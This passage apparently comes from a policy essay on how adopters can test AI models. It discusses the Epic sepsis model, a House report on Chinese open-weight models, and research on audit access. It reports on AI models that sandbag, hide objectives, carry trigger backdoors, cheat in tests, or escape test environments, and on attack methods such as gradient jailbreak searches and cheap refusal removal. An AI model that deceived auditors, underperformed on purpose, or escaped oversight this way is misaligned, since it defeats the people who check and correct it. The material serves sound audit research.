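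*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study compared the model's scores with recorded cases of sepsis in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.0. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

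When the researchers set the alarm at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The researchers also measured what the model added to the doctors' own work. It identified 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time. Any firm could measure what a model adds to its own staff's work, but a supplier's accuracy figure will rarely show this.

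Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and the researcher said Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A supplier can therefore honestly report a figure that is of little use to the buyer, and the buyer may not discover this until it tests the model against its own definition of success.

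At other hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not safely have relied on either Michigan's result or Epic's.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first had used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), and hospitals could now tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

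| Health system | AUC | Alarm score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out because the model had no early blood count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

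The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own AUCs, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the hospitals found. But a buyer who knew only the AUC could still have chosen a poor alarm threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients already met the criteria by then (last column). The number of patients affected depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

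The results also depend on how staff will use the alarms. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms. If it used the alarms only to decide whom to watch for the rest of their stay, it would have to deal with four to eight per case. A hospital has to decide what its nurses will do with an alarm before it can judge whether the model is good enough.

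Wong, Currey and colleagues caution that they collected their data while the new model was already guiding doctors. An alarm may have prompted a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers also did not measure whether fewer patients died. Even so, they recommend that every hospital test the model locally. In August 2025, almost three years after the second version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

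### How many hospitals test what they buy

Many hospitals use models like Epic's without checking them. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. The data come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey that 2,425 hospitals answered, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias*.

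These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. They are self-reported, and a hospital that tested one model out of ten could truthfully say that it evaluates its models. A later survey by the US health department's technology policy office supports this (ASTP, 2025). It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most evaluated models for accuracy and bias and kept checking after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models.

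Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Hospitals that bought a model from their records vendor were less likely to test it, although they had the most to learn from doing so.

### Staff, data and access

The main objection to relying on adopters is that many of them can't test a model themselves. Nong told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit the people they treat. Effective challenge is also hard to arrange in a small firm, because if only one employee understands the model, that person probably chose it.

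Small firms also have less data. Suppose the insurer has only 200 letters with reliable answers, and the model misreads six of them. The measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 6.4%. With 2,000 letters and 60 errors, the range narrows to 2.3–3.8%. Testing for bias takes even more data because the firm has to compare groups of customers, and it may not know which customers belong to which group. The EU's Digital Omnibus now lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only when no other data would do and under strict safeguards.

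Critics add that an adopter can't inspect a hosted model's weights or training data, so it can't judge whether the design is sound. Defenders of in-house testing reply that a firm needs much less access to test its own use of a model than to test the model in general. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network has to search a huge range of possible requests, preferably with the safety filters off. To learn whether the model finds the date in its letters, the insurer only has to send the letters and read the answers. The Michigan researchers likewise tested a proprietary model by comparing its scores with the hospital's records.

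The reply is convincing about access, but firms may still lack the staff or the data. They can reduce both problems. The insurer could run the model silently for a month, recording its answers while clerks process the letters as usual, and so build a test set from work it already pays for. Small firms could also share a method. The four health systems in the second sepsis study used the same definitions and analyses, worked separately on their own patients and pooled only the results. A trade association could organise something similar for insurers, and a firm could hire outside reviewers for work its own staff can't do.

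Some adopters will also gain a right to better access. Under the AI Act, a firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes on the supplier's legal duties. The Digital Omnibus requires the original supplier to give such a firm technical documentation, a list of known weaknesses and targeted access for testing. A supplier can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

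A firm can manage to test its own use of a model only while that use stays narrow. Testing on two thousand letters can show the insurer how well a model extracts dates, but little about how it would handle a letter in which a fraudster had hidden instructions, unless the test included some. If the insurer then lets the model look up policies, email customers and make payments, it has to test the sequences of actions the model might take as well as its answers, and there are far too many sequences to try them all.

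## The case for restricting or isolating models that tests cannot clear

A firm that can't test every sequence of actions can still limit what the model can do, as the insurer does by keeping its model out of the payment system. Some people consider a passed audit weak grounds for trust and want firms to restrict or do without any model that nobody can clear.

A model that passes every test can still fail in use. If it passes 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, Airbnb's AI assistant, which handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, would fail about 24 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests.

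External auditors have the same difficulty. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and that an audit would detect one in five backdoors. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.8%, because four in five models with a backdoor would also pass.

A firm that accepts this argument can refuse a whole class of models, usually by country of origin. Or it can allow a model from anywhere and isolate it by limiting its access to data, its network connections and its permissions.

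### The House investigation of Chinese models

American lawmakers have made a detailed case for excluding models based on their country of origin. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

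Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees studied three companies in detail, all of which supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's machines in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers the assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee asked whether anyone had independently checked the weights for backdoors and, if not, whether Airbnb had discussed the decision not to. Airbnb told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer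 or had a commercial agreement with one.

Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, have tried or at least downloaded models from six or more Chinese developers. The company told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. One model is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

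DoorDash has also published results from DashBench, its internal benchmark for AI code review. Its system pairs a "scout" model, which takes the simpler work, with a stronger "reviewer". On 105 test cases, the production system, which used two Anthropic models, caught 53.6% of the faults, weighted by severity. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as scout and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as reviewer scored highest on this measure. Both models differed from the production pair, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Kimi.

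DashBench could also miss the kind of behaviour that worries the committees. A scout that overlooked one type of security flaw whenever a certain phrase appeared in the code would score just as well as one that didn't, as long as none of the 105 cases contained the phrase.

Anysphere, which makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor, advertised its Composer 2 model as matching the performance of leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The public learned that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on a Chinese model from Moonshot only after an independent developer identified it. A customer that had banned Chinese models could have been using one without knowing.

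Press accounts of the report don't describe how Airbnb or Anysphere tested and approved their models, or how long either company would need to replace them. They mention hosting in the United States for Airbnb but not for Anysphere.

### What ordinary tests may miss

The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The evidence most relevant to an adopter comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's model was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms politically sensitive in China. An ordinary coding test would miss this because its prompts don't mention Chinese politics.

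CrowdStrike's result shows that a widely used model can have a hidden weakness that depends on the wording of a prompt. It doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness, and the committees themselves suggest that it is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules. Now that the weakness is public, a firm can test for it by giving a model the same task with and without the sensitive terms. Weaknesses that appear only under conditions nobody has thought to try are harder to find.

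In their April letter, the committees claimed more than this evidence supports. They told Airbnb that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same censorship rules, but they cited no test of Qwen. The letter also cited tests by CAISI and Cisco in which DeepSeek R1 complied with most or all harmful requests. Those results are a reason to avoid R1 in some uses, but they don't support the claim that tests miss such problems, since ordinary tests found them.

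The fifth finding also draws on evidence of what attackers can do with Chinese models. According to the committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber-attacks on its own. Bot Mutiny adds that cutting the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

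This matters for national security, but the insurer faces the same attackers whether or not it uses Zhipu's model. The $4,400 figure is more useful to an adopter because it shows how cheaply someone could strip the safeguards from a tested model and upload the result under a new name.

### The committees' recommendations

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They would ban Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They would also ban them from federal systems and any work under federal contracts, with narrow waivers.

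In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

Under these proposals, an insurer with no government contracts could probably keep using Qwen to read letters. If it had federal contracts, it would have to find out which of its models were Chinese, including any built into software it had bought.

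### What exclusion and isolation each leave behind

Isolation is easiest to picture for a narrow task. The insurer could run its letter-reading model on a server without internet access. A separate, ordinary program would give the model one letter at a time and accept only a date, a policy number and an amount in return. The model could not look up other customers or start a payment, and a clerk would have to approve any claim above a set sum.

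Even a model with a backdoor could then do little except return a wrong date, number or amount. A fraudster who knew the trigger might still get a small claim overpaid. The insurer could estimate that loss in advance, but not the loss from a model with free access to its systems.

| Risk | Excluding Chinese models | Isolating models from any country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier or its government obtains customers' data | Closes the Chinese route; other hosted suppliers still receive data | Closes it if the firm runs the model on a server with no outside connection |
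| Someone planted a backdoor | Removes one group of possible culprits | Limits what the model can do when triggered, but not what it writes |
| A customer's letter contains hidden instructions | No direct effect | Limits the damage |
| The model gives wrong or slanted answers | Removes slant due to Chinese censorship | Little effect if people act on the answers |
| The model writes insecure code | Removes one known cause | Little effect once the firm uses the code |
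| Sanctions force the firm to drop the model | Removes the risk from sanctions on Chinese developers | No effect |

Exclusion works only if the firm knows where its models came from, as Composer 2 shows. But it can reduce some risks that no test of a model can. In a letter to DoorDash in July, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee noted that the administration might impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had copied American models on a large scale. A firm using one of those companies' models could then have to replace it, even if the model had never caused a problem.

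Isolation works less well when the output itself can do harm. Airbnb's assistant talks to customers directly, so cutting its network access wouldn't stop it from giving thousands of them bad advice. Code from a model like Composer 2 ends up in other companies' products, where isolating the model no longer helps. Isolation also gets more expensive as a firm gives its model more to do. If the insurer wants an agent that looks up policies, emails customers and pays claims, its staff must still do whichever of those tasks it doesn't allow the agent to do.

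The questions in the committees' letter to DoorDash are useful for combining isolation with testing. The committees listed risks that included tampered files, trigger-dependent behaviour, data leaks and misuse of tools. For each risk DoorDash had not tested for, they asked whether it had judged the risk irrelevant, relied on someone else's tests, accepted the risk, or controlled it in some other way. The insurer could answer the same questions about its letter reader. For trigger-dependent behaviour, it would write that it had no adequate test and relied on the narrow output format and the clerk's approval.

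### Replies from those who use Chinese models

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models point out that a firm can run one without sending any data to China. Fortune (2026) reports that companies are adopting these models partly for this reason. The committees agree that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk. A downloaded Chinese model can even be safer in this respect than a closed American one, because, as Brookings notes, customers of a closed model send their data to the company that serves it. But the committees reply that private hosting does not settle how a model will behave once it has access to a firm's code, data and tools. They are right, and this is a reason to restrict a model's access wherever it came from.

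Chinese models also save money and can do good work. The committees acknowledge this, and they found that American developers had yet to match the models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower upfront cost. A firm can partly answer this criticism by including the cost of isolation and of a replacement plan when it compares prices.

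The chairmen worry that cheap models will create dependence. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that widespread use gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. But a firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash's estimates also suggest that dependence varies widely within one company, from almost none to six months' work.

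A model's origin is a poor guide to its behavior. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compares how two Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered 60 questions about software tools. In English, the three mostly agreed. The Chinese models chose Western tools about 96% of the time, and when Kimi K3 recommended a language model, it most often picked Claude. Asking the same questions in Chinese changed the answers, as it did for Kimi K2 Thinking in CAISI's political tests. The study covers product recommendations, so it is weak evidence about security.

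Some critics call the investigation political. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes Chinese industry experts who say that lawmakers want to curb Chinese models and that this will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an interest in promoting this view, but the committees do have aims beyond protecting adopters, such as building up American open-weight developers and punishing Chinese ones for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The committees told DoorDash that unauthorised distillation would not by itself show that a model contains malicious code or compromised weights. An adopter can therefore treat distillation as a reason to expect sanctions without treating it as evidence of a backdoor.

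### Closed American models

The argument from hidden behaviour applies equally to closed American models. An employee or intruder at an American developer could plant a backdoor in a model, and training can also produce unintended behaviour. In Gray Swan's tests, two closed American models cheated in more than half of their runs. Customers can't inspect these models' weights, so they are less likely to find a problem than with a downloaded Chinese model.

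American models can also become unavailable for political reasons. In an August letter, senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to frontier models was strengthening the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight ones (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

An insurer that replaced Qwen with a hosted American model would no longer have to worry about Chinese law or sanctions on Alibaba. But it would give up a fixed copy that it could inspect and keep for a model that the supplier can change or withdraw. It also couldn't isolate the new model completely, because it would have to send every letter outside the company. It could remove names and policy numbers first and keep the model away from payments, but it would have to trust the supplier with the rest of each letter.

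## What can be verified at each level of access

The less a supplier lets outsiders see of a hosted model, the more the insurer has to take on trust. Auditors tend to ask for more access, and suppliers resist because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query access is the minimum an auditor needs. Neither paper reports new experiments. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have since measured how much access helps compared with more queries and computing power, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

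### Two arguments about black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that a language model accepts far more prompts than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results partly reflect those guesses. Auditors also can't tell from outputs alone which part of a system produced a behaviour. If a hosted model doesn't reveal a policyholder's address, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Asking the model helps little, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

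The paper illustrates what more access could add with the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't pander. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could try to train a classifier to detect from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could, the model would apparently have no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. That would be stronger evidence than a collection of harmless conversations, but not proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

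Cen and Alur argue that an auditor can't tell how a model behaves from its training data, training method or design alone, because the same data or method can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. To see what customers will get, the auditor has to query the trained model, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car. The same test can be used on different models and later versions, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal the model's design.

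The two positions are closer than they sound, since both papers would let auditors query the model and would add further access where a claim requires it. Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't enough for every audit, because they can't show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, an auditor with only documents can't run a set of test questions.

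Researchers disagree about how often auditors need full access. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because auditors could not cover many systems if they tailored their methods to each one. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access when people expect closer scrutiny. To prevent leaks, they suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights, or secure rooms at the developer's offices. Embedded evaluators extend the second approach by working inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

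Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide how much evidence to demand. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor must first choose a presumption. The supplier does best by disclosing little if the auditor presumes that the model meets the requirement until the evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to disclose more if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A buyer can set this presumption itself. If the insurer lets no model read claim letters until someone has shown an error rate below 3%, missing evidence counts against the supplier.

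### What each level adds

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can check most claims about how well it does a task. The insurer can measure how often the model gets the date of loss wrong, and testers can attack its safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. Outputs are also enough to check many claims about discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries and a realistic set of applicants. Queries can't establish why the tool prefers one group, or how it would treat an applicant unlike any in the set.

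Investigators sometimes lack even this minimum. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

The next level of access adds output probabilities. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and it assigns a probability to each candidate before one is chosen. Two replies might both give 14 March as the date of loss, one with a probability of 99% and the other with 51%, and only someone who sees the probabilities can tell that the second could easily have been a different date. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so the insurer would still have to compare its answers with the clerks' records. Attackers, and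 auditors who imitate them, can use the probabilities to alter a prompt bit by bit, keeping each change that makes a forbidden answer more likely, even while the model still refuses.

With the weights, an auditor can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The auditor can also calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and software can use this to search for attacks. The search often finds strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to type, so it tests a claim about safeguards much more rigorously than people can by hand. Some of these attacks also work on models that the attacker can't inspect. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open-source models. But they call the thorough analysis of large models an open challenge, so an auditor with the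 weights still can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

Fine-tuning, or training a model a little further, can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally display. A developer may have trained a model to refuse requests for attack code, and a small number of new examples may undo that. Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In a game run largely by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models distracting quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

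At first the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. After 160 hours it had classified one model correctly. It mistook all three normal models for sandbaggers, because their quirks set off the probes and looked suspicious in the transcripts, and it missed one of the two real sandbaggers. An Alignment Forum post, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, adds that the team's report recommended deploying only the sandbagger it had missed.

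The team then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It also raised some normal models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning was therefore better for measuring what a model could do than for detecting sandbagging. That measurement may be enough for a buyer worried about dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that training on other tasks did not work, and that models with planted passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

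To see how the developer worked, an auditor needs the training data and internal documents. The auditor can search the data for illegal or copyrighted material, documents planted to corrupt the model, and answers to public tests. The documents can show what the developer decided and why. Cen and Alur give the example of a Facebook ranking formula that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which spread emotional posts more widely. The company didn't detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public heard about them from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula might have made Facebook justify it sooner, but could not have predicted from the formula alone how the finished system would behave.

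### The hidden-objective game and a larger test

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested what auditors with different levels of access could find. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have systematic biases, which a language model can learn to exploit instead of giving better answers. The researchers trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

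*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed. This supports the case for more access, but the evidence comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data.

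*AuditBench* is a much larger test, and its results are less favourable to white-box access. It uses 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to reveal it when asked. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

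With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No tool that used the model's activations did as well. With one that altered the activations to make the model more honest, success fell to 22.3%. The altered model often reported faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

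Access to activations did help with some models. When the researchers taught the behaviour through written descriptions and trained concealment with the weaker of two methods, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the tools lowered it by about four percentage points. The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model passed off hard-coded answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. A white-box tool correctly identified activity related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of what such tools reveal.

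The 58.0% figure depends on prompting the model outside the chat format, which a hosted service may not allow. For customers limited to chat, 35.5% is the better estimate of what queries can find. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. In the sandbagging game, the team wrongly flagged all three of the harmless models.

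### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: how far inside a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing power it had. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit with the resources allowed. They measured computing power by the probe's size and tested each probe on cases it had not seen. They repeated every combination 64 times.

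| | Fairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the auditor had to find out | How far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | Whether a reported answer is the model's answer to that query or to another one | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
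| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

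The hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers gave access to them starting at the output end and working backwards, so each level of access included all the previous levels.

For fairness, more access cut the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. If the insurer wants to know whether a model flags claims from one group more often than another, it should collect more letters before it asks for activations.

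The second task simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to separate real answers from substituted ones, and its score was the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

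These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute queries on which the model was roughly as confident as on the real one. When they tried cruder substitutes, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost every time.

The test for lies used existing transcripts in which a language model had to say whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". The model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. Giving the probe access to one of the model's hidden layers raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

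Averaged over the four models, queries could not fully replace access to hidden layers. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The benefit of access also varied by model. With a mid-sized probe and 3,000 transcripts, full access added 0.21 to the AUC of 0.78 from reply text alone on Mistral, but only 0.08 to the 0.91 on Gemma.

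Goyal and colleagues draw level curves, which join combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. On Mistral, with the largest probe, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and the word probabilities scored 0.883, while an auditor with 180 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.884. The two are on practically the same curve, so at that point access to one hidden layer made up for having about 2,800 fewer transcripts.

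The number of extra transcripts needed to make up for lack of access to a hidden layer differs between models. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities did about as well as 100 with a hidden layer. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities did worse than 100 with a hidden layer, so extra transcripts could not make up for the missing access within the range tested. In the task with substituted answers, no number of queries improved the result for an auditor who saw only predictions.

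A more serious limit is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most access and data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes did worst when a model under pressure from a user with harmful intentions had deliberately chosen a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts made the average slightly worse for probes with access to hidden layers, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. A supplier's 99% score for a white-box lie detector is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the supplier also discloses which kinds of lies the detector was trained on.

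The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark data with known answers. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better auditing method might get more from the same resources. Drawing a level curve requires full access and the right answers, so an adopter can't draw one for a closed model. It can only get a rough idea from models that researchers have been able to access fully.

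### What an adopter can check for itself

With white-box access to a downloaded copy of Qwen, the insurer could attack the model with the strongest known methods, train probes on its activations and fine-tune it to see what it can do. The insurer usually couldn't check what Alibaba trained the model on, what Alibaba's own tests found or whether Alibaba's staff followed their procedures. White-box work also takes skill. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually needs carefully chosen settings, which developers may take weeks or months to find and an outsider may have to work out again.

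Customers of a hosted model usually see only outputs and, on some services, probabilities. A few suppliers also let customers fine-tune a model on the supplier's machines without seeing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

Outputs are enough to check the insurer's everyday claims, such as how often the model misreads a date or whether it treats two groups of customers differently. For these, a limited budget is best spent on testing more letters. To check a claim that the model doesn't deceive its users, the insurer would do better to look for a reviewer who has seen inside the model. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditors had, and a buyer should look for this before reading the result, because a finding of no hidden behaviour means much less if the auditor could only chat with the model.

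If a supplier refuses access to activations, the buyer or its auditor could instead ask for output probabilities and a larger allowance of queries. In the lie-detection task, probabilities raised the AUC on Mistral from 0.798 to 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe, but on Gemma they raised it by only 0.007.

To settle how much access is enough, researchers would have to vary one kind of access at a time on models like those that firms buy. They would need some models without faults and some with faults, including some that arose by accident in training. Equally skilled teams would work for the same number of hours, some with queries only, some with queries and the weights, and some with queries and the training data. The researchers would count the faults that teams reported wrongly as well as those they missed. Buyers could stop asking suppliers for more access to check a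 given kind of claim if the query-only teams, given enough queries, did as well as the others on it. If those teams kept falling short however many queries they sent, a buyer would have good reason to reject any query-only audit of that kind of claim.

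## Whether tests can find behaviour that a model hides or rarely shows

Even if the insurer gets all the access it asks for and finds nothing wrong in thousands of tests, the model could still fail too rarely for the tests to catch it, have a backdoor whose trigger none of the tests included, or behave better when its input looks like a test. Testers can calculate how strongly the results count as evidence against rare failures, but not against backdoors or a model that behaves differently when tested.

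### Rare failures

Let p be the share of cases on which a model fails, and let each test be an independent random draw from those cases. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

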